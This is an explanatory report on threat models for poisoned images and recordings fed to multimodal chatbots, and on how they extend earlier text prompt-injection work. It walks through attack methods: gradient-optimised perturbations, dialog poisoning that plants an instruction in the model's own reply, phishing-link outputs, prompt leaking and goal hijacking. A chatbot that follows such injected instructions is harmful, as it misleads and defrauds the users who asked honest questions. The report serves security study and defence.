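# Threat models for poisoned images and recordings given to multimodal chatbots, and their relation to earlier prompt-injection threat models

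## What is a threat model, and how does a chatbot take in pictures and sound?

A multimodal chatbot is a program, built around a large language model, that answers questions about pictures and recordings as well as typed text. Much of what users give it comes from other people, such as photos from websites or voice messages. For example, a user might receive a recording by email, ask a chatbot to describe it, and get an answer containing a link to a phishing site, a page that imitates a trustworthy one to collect passwords. The sender, rather than the user or the chatbot's developer, caused the link to appear by altering the sound so that a model processing it produces the sender's text. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used this method to obtain a phishing message from PandaGPT, an open-source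 chatbot.

Prompt injection is security researchers' term for placing instructions in a model's input so that it does something its user or developer did not ask for. To judge how serious an injection is, they first write a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows, and can change, and who is harmed.

| Part | What it states | The phishing recording |
|---|---|---|
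| Attacker | Who causes the harm | A stranger who alters a recording and sends it |
| Aim | What the attacker wants | An answer that carries the stranger's link |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model and the conversation | The model's internals, but not what the user will type |
| Capability | What the attacker can change | The sound in one file, plus whatever persuades the user to submit it |
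| Victim | Who bears the harm | The user, who asked an honest question |

The first four parts are standard. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive systems such as image classifiers by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. A threat model for a chatbot must also specify the victim, because the user may be the attacker (direct injection) or the victim (indirect injection).

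NIST uses "poisoning" to mean tampering with a model or its training data. In this report, a poisoned recording changes only the model's input and leaves the model as its maker released it.

Most of the argument is about the knowledge row. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model, which they defend as realistic because developers publish capable models openly and closed ones may leak. The assumption plainly holds for PandaGPT, but for a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret, someone has to show that the attack works without access to them.

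### One sequence for everything

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text often no longer than a word. The software converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It joins the chatbot developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any file the user adds into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next.

That arrangement doesn't enforce any distinction between instructions and material to work on. David C compares it with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can pass a value to a database through a parameterised query, and the database engine will not execute that value as a command, whatever it contains. He writes that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction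 between "data" and "instruction".

Developers put tags around the user's words, the model's own earlier output and any outside material, and train the model to give these parts different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much those tags affect the model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the activations. They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. On average, it gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was inside the user's tag, which showed that the style of the writing had outweighed the tags.

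This matters for security because the developer controls the tags while an attacker controls the style. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent (a model that can call tools, such as sending mail or writing files) to leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where their measure of confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These experiments used text, but it seems fair to infer that the result carries over to pictures, since images and sound end up in the same sequence as text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the input to their two target models as a single sequence, with the embeddings of the text followed by the encoding of the picture or sound.

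### How a picture gets in

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Software usually resizes the picture before the model receives it. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, the software resizes the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, which cuts off the ends of a long picture. The model therefore receives a different picture from the one on the user's screen, and an attacker's alteration has an effect only if it survives these changes.

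The picture then goes to the vision encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers describing what is there. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. The encoder cuts a picture 896 pixels square into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of roughly 56 pixels a side.

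The last step, projection, converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. LLaVA, an early open design and the other target of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, does this with a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, describes multiplying the encoder's output by this matrix to get tokens with the same number of dimensions as word embeddings. The language model then processes the tokens for a patch of sky in the same way as the embedding of the word "sky".

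Newer models keep the basic design but vary its parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an encoder that accepts pictures at their original resolution and a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token. The model also feeds visual information from inside the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), one version of Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, has no vision encoder. It uses a single matrix multiplication to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's space. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, does something similar with a four-layer network, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026).

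A separate encoder is often a published component. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained, and Qwen's was initialized from official SigLIP-2 checkpoints and then trained further. An attacker who knows which encoder a chatbot uses therefore knows a good part of the path from pixel to answer, even if the language model behind it is secret. Dropping the encoder removes that shared part but leaves very little between the raw pixels and the language model. Google DeepMind presents the change as a way to do without separate encoders and reduce memory fragmentation, which doesn't show whether such a model is easier or harder to steer.

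Models that can read text in images are also exposed to a simpler attack, visible-text injection, in which an attacker writes an instruction into a picture as readable words. This needs no mathematics. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried adding plain written or spoken prompts to their files. It did not work on LLaVA or PandaGPT, though they thought it might work on models trained to read text or follow voice commands. Such training is now routine. Qwen collected 30 million samples of real-world images to teach its model to read text, a feature its customers want for photographs of receipts and forms.

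### How sound gets in

A chatbot takes in sound by one of two routes, and which one it uses matters more to an attacker than any difference among the designs for taking in images.

The older route is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model receives only that transcript. Tone of voice, music and background noise are lost. *FireRedChat* (2025), which describes a voice system available in both forms, counts this loss as a drawback. The cascade has some security benefit, because whatever the attacker wants the language model to act on must first appear as words in the transcript, where a developer can log it, filter it or show it to the user. However, the recogniser can also be attacked. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner, who could make a recording that sounded very much like an existing one but that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text they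 chose.

An audio-language model takes in sound directly. The smaller Gemma 4 models cut a recording into 40-millisecond pieces, measure how much energy each piece has at different pitches, and pass the result through an audio encoder to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version skips the encoder for sound too. It projects each piece, which is 640 numbers at 16,000 samples a second, straight into the space it uses for words. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some models that keep the sound as continuous values, some that convert it into tokens from a fixed list, and at least one that does both.

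This direct route lets an attacker use any part of the recording, including hiss and music, and there may be no transcript for anyone to check. It also makes it harder to separate the user's question from the material it is about. Chen and colleagues point out that in a voice chat, the same audio input may hold the user's spoken request, the recording the user wants analysed, or both.

The two routes may differ little in practice. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared direct speech models with cascades built on the same language model and found some of them hard to tell apart. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox, a direct model, agreed almost perfectly with its matching cascade (0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its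 cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where a transcript should be enough. Billa also found the literal transcript forming inside the direct models' activations.

I would not rely on this for security. Billa's clips were synthetic speech and television dialogue, some with added babble, and none was made by an attacker. Two systems can give the same answers to ordinary speech and yet react differently to sound tuned against one of them. And a text filter can't check a transcript that forms inside a model's activations.

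### Small changes to many numbers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to pixels or sound samples, computed by optimisation, that alters a model's output. If $x$ is the original file and $\delta$ (delta) the change, the model receives

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every value } i.$$

The second part is the size limit, $\varepsilon$. If a pixel in a grey picture has a brightness of 120, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the attacker may set that pixel anywhere from 112 to 128. A shift of 8 is about 3% of the scale, and hardly anyone would see it on a single pixel. But the attacker may change every pixel, raising some values and lowering others. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and many small changes can add up to a large change in what the model produces.

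NIST also lists attacks that measure a perturbation by the number of values it changes or by its overall size, instead of by the largest change to any one value. None of these directly measures what people notice, and some studies set no limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set none and did not aim for stealth, so their demonstrations show that a picture or sound can carry an instruction, but not that it can do so unnoticed.

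Pixels and sound samples are easier to optimize for an attack than words because they can be changed in tiny steps. Changing a pixel from 120 to 121 usually shifts the model's output only slightly. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel at once whether making it brighter or darker would bring the output closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in those directions and calculates again. Pixels are whole numbers, but their 256 levels are fine enough that the attacker can treat them as continuous and round the values at the end.

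Words can't be changed in such small steps. No word lies partway between "invoice" and "invitation", and swapping one for the other abruptly changes the sentence's meaning in a way any reader can see. Attackers can still search for effective wording by trying substitutions, with the gradient as a rough guide at best, and NIST records every major class of attack against text models. Some of the same difficulty arises with sound models that convert audio into tokens from a fixed list, because the conversion interrupts the gradient. Chen and colleagues had to use estimation to get around this.

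### What the attacker has, and how often it works

The calculation above needs the model's weights, and studies differ considerably in whether they assume the attacker has them. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. A surrogate is a model that the attacker has in full and uses in place of the real target to build the attack. An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another.

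NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong but says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. It considers black-box attacks more practical. Attackers can also have varying degrees of partial knowledge, as they would with a chatbot whose vision encoder is published but whose language model is secret.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. Chen and colleagues report average rates of 0.79 to 0.96 across 13 audio-language models, tested on user requests that were not used to build the attack. An attempt succeeded if the model showed the misbehaviour the attacker had chosen. The study covered six kinds, ranging from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. The attacker had access to the model's architecture and parameters and could alter the recording, but could not hear or change what the user asked.

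## What did the text-based threat models assume?

In 2022, researchers wrote the first threat models for prompt injection, which covered applications that took in only text. The attacker in these models was the application's own user. In February 2023, researchers first described a stranger planting a message for someone else's chatbot, and later work on images and sound builds on that case.

### The user as attacker

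On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted on Twitter about an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a passage that contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when he warned it that the passage might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name "prompt injection". He took the name from SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own.

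The AI safety startup Preamble had already reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" ten days later, and Willison (2025) credits that user with coining it.

Willison attributed prompt injection to the way developers built GPT-3 applications, which was by joining strings. A translation service's prompt, for example, was a fixed sentence from the developer followed by whatever the user typed. He hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, but a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had them and that injection still worked through the data input. In April 2023 Willison added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with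 the models available then.

The first public victim of prompt injection was Remoteli.io, a company that lists remote jobs and ran a GPT-3 Twitter bot that replied to tweets about remote work. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, users got the bot to repeat embarrassing phrases, and it shut down after hundreds of people had tried the trick. One user got it to recite the instructions its developer had written. The harm fell on the developer, who was embarrassed and lost a product, rather than on the people typing to the bot.

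Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested two kinds of attack. Goal hijacking means getting the model to print a string of the attacker's choice instead of doing the application's job. Prompt leaking means getting it to print the developer's instructions, which may be a trade secret and can help an attacker plan the next attempt. They tried handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. With the best settings in the main tests, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6%.

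These rates depended heavily on the attack's wording and the model. Rewording the request raised leaking from 2.9% to 23.6%. Hijacking succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless target string and 49.3% with a violent one. Across models, hijacking ranged from 13.8% on the smallest to 58.6% on the newest, which Perez and Ribeiro take as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. But text-babbage-001 was hijacked more often (29.5%) than the more capable text-curie-001 (23.8%), and the biggest gap is between two versions of the same model, davinci. The 35 prompts were also templates, so the rates are weak evidence about products with filters around them.

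The attacker in these experiments needs no expertise. Perez and Ribeiro describe "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned agents". Because the attacker is the user, they have the large advantage of seeing the answer and being able to try again. GPT-3's output varied from one attempt to the next, so an attacker could succeed through persistence alone.

This view of the attacker persisted into 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, published that year, reports on a worldwide competition in attacking language models and defines prompt injection as overriding the original instructions with special user input.

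### The stranger as attacker

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described what they called indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user writes the hostile text. Search chatbots and email assistants read outside material, so an attacker who can add text to that material can reach the model without opening the application. In the paper's threat model, the attacker needs little technical skill and hardly any knowledge of the model, and the person harmed is usually a user who asked an ordinary question.

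They list four delivery methods. In passive injection, the attacker puts text where an application is likely to retrieve it, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, and may use search engine optimisation to make the page rank higher. In active injection, the attacker sends the text, for example in an email that an assistant or spam filter will process. In user-driven injection, the attacker tricks the user into entering the text. In hidden injection, the attacker conceals the text, for example by encoding it, putting it in an image, or planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

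Hidden injection is a different kind of category from the first three, which describe how the text reaches the model. It describes what the text looks like when it arrives, so an attacker can combine it with any of them. A threat model for poisoned images has to describe both delivery and appearance.

Greshake and colleagues sort the possible harms into six groups, and they demonstrated something in each.

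| Harm | What they demonstrated | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes a journalist into giving a real name, which a link or search can then carry to the attacker | Their own test application; Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot announces a gift card and asks the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Answers contain malicious links; an email assistant forwards the injection to every contact | Bing Chat; their own test application |
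| Intrusion | The model fetches fresh orders from the attacker's server, or picks up the injection again from its stored notes; a poisoned package alters code suggestions | Their own test application; GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false summaries, suppresses a newspaper, or denies that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot stalls on pointless tasks or runs corrupted searches | Bing Chat |

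The test application was a chat program built on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, with search, email and memory tools that returned content the researchers had prepared. To test Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, they hid hostile text in the comments of local web pages and opened the pages beside the chatbot's sidebar in the Edge browser. This let them attack a real product without putting anything on the public web. Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was a harder target because the attack was very sensitive to context and lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins.

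The paper gives no success rates. Greshake and colleagues say that a rate would be hard to define for a conversation that changes with every reply, and they left it to later work. They report that their prompts often worked as first written, even with spelling mistakes. Some of the demonstrations start from a model that the attacker has already compromised, so they show what an injection can do once it reaches the model, but not that it will reach the model.

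Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, yet followed such prompts when they came from a web page. Microsoft seems to have built its filter for the threat model of 2022, in which the attacker types the prompt into the chat.

However, an indirect attacker sees less of the conversation than a direct one. The answer goes to the user, and the attacker may never see it. Someone targeting Bing Chat could test the attack on their own copy of the browser, but couldn't know what the victim would ask or what was already in the conversation.

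### The user who pastes in the attack

User-driven injection closely resembles a person giving a chatbot a poisoned file. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website adds a hostile prompt to any text a visitor copies. The visitor then delivers the attack by pasting the text into ChatGPT with a question. They also imagine attackers who promise an amusing answer to persuade users to try a prompt in a language the users can't read.

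The idea of a victim who brings the attack into the chat already existed in 2023, so it did not originate in work on images. But the paper gives it only one paragraph, the clipboard exploit is someone else's, and none of the paper's own demonstrations tests whether real users would paste such text. The attack also relies on haste or a language barrier, because pasted text normally sits in the message box until the user presses send, and a careful person could read it there.

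The paper's next paragraph, on hidden injection, mentions images as a place to conceal a prompt. But Greshake and colleagues never describe a user who, in good faith, uploads a stranger's picture that has no visible text.

The paper also includes an image containing an injection that made LLaVA misclassify what the image showed. The researchers knew of no earlier visual prompt injection. The example must have been added in a revision, since the paper describes LLaVA as an attempt to reproduce abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released only in March 2023. The paper distinguishes the attack from older adversarial perturbations because the injection targets the language model rather than the part that processes images.

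It's a single example, and they claim only "some success". They leave making such prompts more reliable and less visible to people for future work. Later that year, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried written prompts on LLaVA and failed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because getting a model to give a wrong label may be easier than getting it to carry out an arbitrary instruction, but there is no way to tell without success rates from either group.

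### A definition that can be measured

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, turned this collection of cases into a definition. The user's task, which they call the target task, consists of an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The application joins them and sends the result to the model $f$, so the user normally receives

$$f(s^t \oplus x^t),$$

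where $\oplus$ means joining two strings end to end. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is a procedure that uses these to turn the clean data into compromised data:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e).$$

The application then returns $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. The attack succeeds if this response accomplishes the injected task instead of the user's.

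Their running example is a hiring manager who uses an application to screen résumés. The instruction $s^t$ asks whether the applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library, and the data $x^t$ is the text of the résumé. Suppose the applicant has one year, so the correct answer is "no". The applicant adds two things to the end of the résumé, an instruction $s^e$ that tells the model to print a word and data $x^e$ that is the word "yes". The application sends the question and the altered résumé to the model as one string, and the manager reads "yes". The answer doesn't look odd, because "yes" is a plausible reply to the manager's question.

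The attacker in this threat model can change the data but not the instruction or the language model itself. They know that a language model is being used, but Liu and colleagues assume that they don't know which one or what instruction it has received. The definition doesn't specify who supplies the data, so it covers both a user who types hostile text into a translation service and a stranger who plants the text on a web page, as long as it's possible to identify which part of the input is data.

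Separating the instruction from the data can be hard in an open chat. If a user types a question and pastes a snippet underneath, both arrive in one message, and only the user knows where the question ends and the snippet begins. An uploaded picture is easier to separate, since the file is the data and the typed question is the instruction. The definition therefore extends naturally to images, but the attacks that Liu and colleagues built from it don't, because they all join strings, and an adversarial perturbation doesn't contain $s^e$ or $x^e$ as words.

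Liu and colleagues took seven common language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and used each as both the user's task and the injected task. They ran the resulting 49 combinations on ten models and scored the attacks in two ways. The attack success value measures how well the model performs the injected task, and the matching rate measures how closely its response agrees with the one it gives when asked for the injected task openly. The two scores can differ when an attacker takes control of a model that is bad at the injected task. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer about whether a message is spam when asked directly and when attacked, the attack counts as a failure under the attack success value and a success under the matching rate.

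Their strongest attack, which combined several earlier tricks, averaged 0.62 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second. I find the simplest attack more informative. On GPT-4, adding the injected task to the data without any trick scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the individual tricks, and the developer's instruction and the data were in separate, labelled messages. Larger models also tended to be easier to attack (a correlation of 0.63), although OpenAI has not published the size given for GPT-4.

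Later papers still use this vocabulary. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against varied pairs of target and injected prompts, and the benchmark *PIArena* (2026) describes defences by whether the model can still perform the target task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that an attacker needs only one success, so the chance that a given attack eventually works may matter more than averages like those above, which give the share of test prompts on which it works.

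### What the text models took for granted

Much of this work rests on three assumptions that are seldom stated explicitly. All three have exceptions even when the input is only text.

| Assumption | Where it fits | Where text already strains it |
|---|---|---|
| The system fetches the hostile content | Web search, code completion | A user pastes in a snippet copied from the attacker's site |
| The instruction is readable language | Handwritten prompts on web pages and in emails | White-on-white text, encoded text, optimised strings |
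| The attacker needs no model weights | GPT-3, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, all attacked from outside | Strings found by calculating gradients |

The assumption about fetching is the weakest. It was never true of direct injection, and even in Greshake and colleagues' experiments with Bing Chat, the user opens the page and asks about it. Retrieval mainly adds reach, because one poisoned page can affect everyone whose search returns it, while a pasted snippet affects one person each time. That is a good reason to worry more about retrieval, but the pasted snippet is still the same sort of attack.

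Whether a person can read an injected instruction depends on the form in which they see it. Liu and colleagues note that an applicant could print the extra text in white letters on a white page. The manager wouldn't see it on the page, but anyone who checked the text extracted from the PDF would. The same is true of the comments in the web pages of Greshake and colleagues, who also got Bing Chat to act on a prompt encoded in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. No one could read that prompt at a glance, though decoding it gives ordinary English. Goodside later demonstrated an injection made of invisible text, as Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts. A user who pasted such text wouldn't see it in the message box.

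Optimised strings are a harder test because they often look like nonsense. Reading the exact text the model received may therefore reveal that something is wrong without revealing what the attacker wants. In *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024), for example, Huang, Wang and colleagues search for a fixed string that makes a model return the attacker's chosen response whatever the user has asked. Such strings are the nearest thing in text to a perturbed image. A week after Willison's post, Clark (2022) had already compared prompt injection with the subtly distorted images that fool image classifiers, in *Import AI 303*.

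These strings also break the assumption that the attacker lacks access to the model's weights, since Huang and colleagues work with white-box access. But text attacks don't require that access. It may help an attacker find a string that works across many user requests, but according to Liu and colleagues' figures, an attacker can also do well without it by writing a sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had no such alternative with pictures in 2023. Of the three assumptions, this one holds up best for text, though an attacker without the weights may still have useful knowledge. An attacker who can guess the user's task, for example, can fit the injection to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes the attacker's main difficulty as writing a string that works, often without having seen the developer's instructions.

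## What changes when the user hands over the poisoned file?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a stranger can attack a chatbot with no web search, email access or other tools, because the user brings material in. Someone finds an interesting picture on a website or gets a voice message, gives the file to the chatbot and asks about it. If an attacker has altered the file, the attacker's content is now in the conversation. This is user-carried injection, in which the victim unknowingly delivers the attack. A developer who thinks of indirect injection as a retrieval problem might overlook it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe it as an expansion of the threat model of Greshake and colleagues, whose short passage on users pasting in hostile text comes closest to it.

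Isolation still limits the damage, because a chatbot without tools can't forward the injection to the user's contacts or fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. The remaining harms come through the text the user reads, such as a false summary or a link to a phishing site, and most of them require the user to believe the answer or act on it.

A careful user also can't check a file by reading it, as they could a pasted snippet of text. They might notice a patch of odd colour in a photo, but that won't tell them what sentence the model will produce.

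### What the attacker can and can't do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues make four assumptions.

- The user is honest and wants to know something about the file.
- The chatbot is the one its developer released, and the attacker hasn't tampered with it beforehand.
- The attacker has white-box access to the target model.
- The user asks the chatbot about the file, but the attacker neither sees nor controls the rest of the conversation, before or after.

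The attacker knows everything about the model but almost nothing about the conversation. The threat model also makes a large assumption in the attacker's favour, that the user will ask about the file. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest ways to get the user to ask, including pictures in marketing emails, a photo in a job application, WhatsApp voice messages and advertising banners. They didn't test any of these on real people.

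They also want the altered file to keep its visible or audible content so that the model can still talk about it. This is a goal for the attack rather than an assumption about the world, and it ruled out one of their first approaches.

### Two approaches that failed

The obvious approach of writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording failed on both models, although Greshake and colleagues give one example of visible text misleading LLaVA. Later tests suggest that the written instructions failed because the models couldn't read them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, tried faint lettering on LLaVA and two other early open models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. It failed on all three because they couldn't recognise even black words on a white background, so the result doesn't show that newer models that can read such text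 would resist the attack.

The other approach was to disguise the file as text inside the model. Let $w$ be the attacker's text, $\theta_{emb}$ the step that turns text into embeddings, and $\phi_{enc}$ the encoder for pictures or sound. The attacker looks for an altered file $x^{w}$ such that

$$\phi_{enc}(x^{w}) = \theta_{emb}(w).$$

If such a file existed, the language model would receive the same numbers as if someone had typed $w$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute their failure to find one mainly to the modality gap.

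Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They found that models such as CLIP place pictures and texts "at arm's length" in the space the two are supposed to share. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for captions, and it is trained to pick out the right caption for each picture in a batch. To do this, it only has to place the right caption closer to the picture than the wrong ones. A photo of a dog can be closer to "a dog" than to any other caption even when all the photos are in one region and all the captions are in another.

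Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. An untrained network confines its outputs to a narrow cone, so the outputs of two encoders start out in separate regions, and training then keeps them a certain distance apart. Others disagree, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training and flawed training data. But the gap is well established, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in CLIP-style models.

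Bagdasaryan and colleagues use the idea a little loosely. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of two encoders trained together, whereas LLaVA and PandaGPT attach a picture encoder to a language model with its own, separately trained embeddings. If encoders trained to match still produce embeddings that lie apart, it's reasonable to expect that unrelated ones will too. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no measurement of the distance, and their notation leaves out the projection step, which developers train so that the language model can use the encoder's output.

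Their other two obstacles don't depend on the gap. The first is size. ImageBind, PandaGPT's encoder, condenses a whole file into a single vector, as large as the embedding of one token in the language model, so a twelve-token instruction, which needs twelve such vectors, doesn't fit. The second is that a successful injection would defeat its own purpose, because the attacker's words would replace the picture inside the model, and the model could no longer answer questions about the picture.

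Because of this failure, the threat model has to assume an attacker with more access to the model. To match embeddings, an attacker would need only the encoder, the projection and the language model's table of word embeddings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead targeted the model's answer, which also requires gradients through the entire language model.

### Aiming at the answer

They searched for the change to the file that makes the attacker's chosen text the likeliest reply:

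$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(\theta(\theta_{emb}(x^T) \,\|\, \phi_{enc}(x^I + \delta)),\; y^*\big)$$

Here $x^I$ is the original picture or recording, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $x^T$ is the user's typed question. The symbol $\|$ joins the embedded question and the encoded file into one sequence, from which the language model $\theta$ predicts a reply. The attacker wants the reply to be $y^*$, and $L$ is a penalty for how far the model is from giving it. The whole line means "find the $\delta$ that makes the penalty as small as possible".

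The penalty is cross-entropy, which is easiest to follow one token at a time. If $y^*$ consists of the tokens $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$, then

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p\big(y^*_j \mid x^T,\, x^I+\delta,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token when the earlier ones are already in place. If the model considers the first token of the attacker's sentence a one-in-a-thousand choice, that token adds 6.9 to the penalty. If changes to the pixels raise the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.1. When every token has a high probability, the model will usually write out the whole sentence by itself.

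The formula has no counterpart to the size limit $\varepsilon$, so the attacker may change the file as much as necessary. It also contains the user's question $x^T$, which the attacker doesn't have. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose substituting known questions from a plausible set. In their demonstrations, the user always opens by asking the chatbot to describe the image or the sound. Nassi's (2023) slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds*, show the attacker preparing the file with nearly the same request. The demonstrations therefore cover a user who asks the expected question, but provide little evidence about one who uploads a bird recording and asks whether the species lives in Norway.

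### One bad answer, or a bad conversation

The same method gives two attacks, depending on whom $y^*$ addresses.

In a targeted-output attack, $y^*$ is a message for the user, and the attack ends after one reply. The phishing recording from the first section is an example. Its bait is a link to learn more about the "very rare bird" that made the sound, according to Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio* (2023). Nassi's list of uses includes misinformation and propaganda. It also includes a use with no victim in the chat, in which someone hides a message in a picture to get it past a censor and the recipient asks a chatbot to reveal it.

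In dialog poisoning, $y^*$ contains an instruction $w$ meant for the model. One of the demonstrations is a recording that makes PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy. In the first turn, the user submits the recording with a question, and the optimised sound makes the model produce a reply that contains the instruction. So far the user has only had a strange answer. In the second turn, the user types another question, $x^T_2$. The model doesn't remember the first turn, so the software sends it the conversation so far along with the new question:

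$$y_2 = \theta\big(x^T_1 \,\|\, x^{I*} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x^T_2\big)$$

The altered recording is $x^{I*}$, and $y_2$ is the second reply. The instruction $w$ is now ordinary text in the sequence, placed where the model's own words belong. If the user then asks what to cook, that question follows a commitment to bring up Italy, and the model is likely to answer the question and mention Italy.

The attacker thus needs the optimisation only for the first reply. After that, the attack relies on the chatbot keeping track of the conversation and following instructions, as a good chatbot does anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attack is limited by how well the chatbot does these things, not by the method of injection, so a better chatbot would be more vulnerable, at least in this respect. The effect lasts as long as the poisoned reply stays in the history that the software sends.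 The altered file stays in the history too, and the researchers didn't test how much of the later behaviour comes from the file and how much from $w$.

They considered two ways of placing the instruction $w$ in the first reply. One was to forge the marker that opens a user's turn, so that $w$ would look like the user's words, but a developer can filter that marker out. They chose instead to make the model state, as itself, that it would follow the instruction. This fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that a passage's style can influence a model more than its tags do.

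### The demonstrations of 2023

The evidence is a set of example conversations with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and PandaGPT. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got LLaVA to talk like Harry Potter and like a pirate, and to mention a cow while otherwise describing the picture correctly. They also blended a painting of a crying boy with an instruction to tell the user how to burn the house down. PandaGPT produced a phishing message from a picture as well as from the bird recording. The attacks ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so a hobbyist with the model's weights could carry them out.

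Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no success rates. They warn that repeating their examples may produce different conversations, because the models generate words partly at random. They fairly call the examples initial proofs of concept, which show that the attack can happen on two small models but not how often it would. The claim that the altered file keeps its meaning for the model also rests on examples, such as the cow.

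The attack is weakest on stealth. In several cases the perturbations changed only an unimportant strip of the picture and looked like a processing fault, but Nassi concedes in slides that the changes may be visible, that compression may spoil them, and that each model needs its own perturbation. Dark Reading reported that one goal of the research was to inject prompts in a way the user couldn't detect, which is a more ambitious goal than the paper's.

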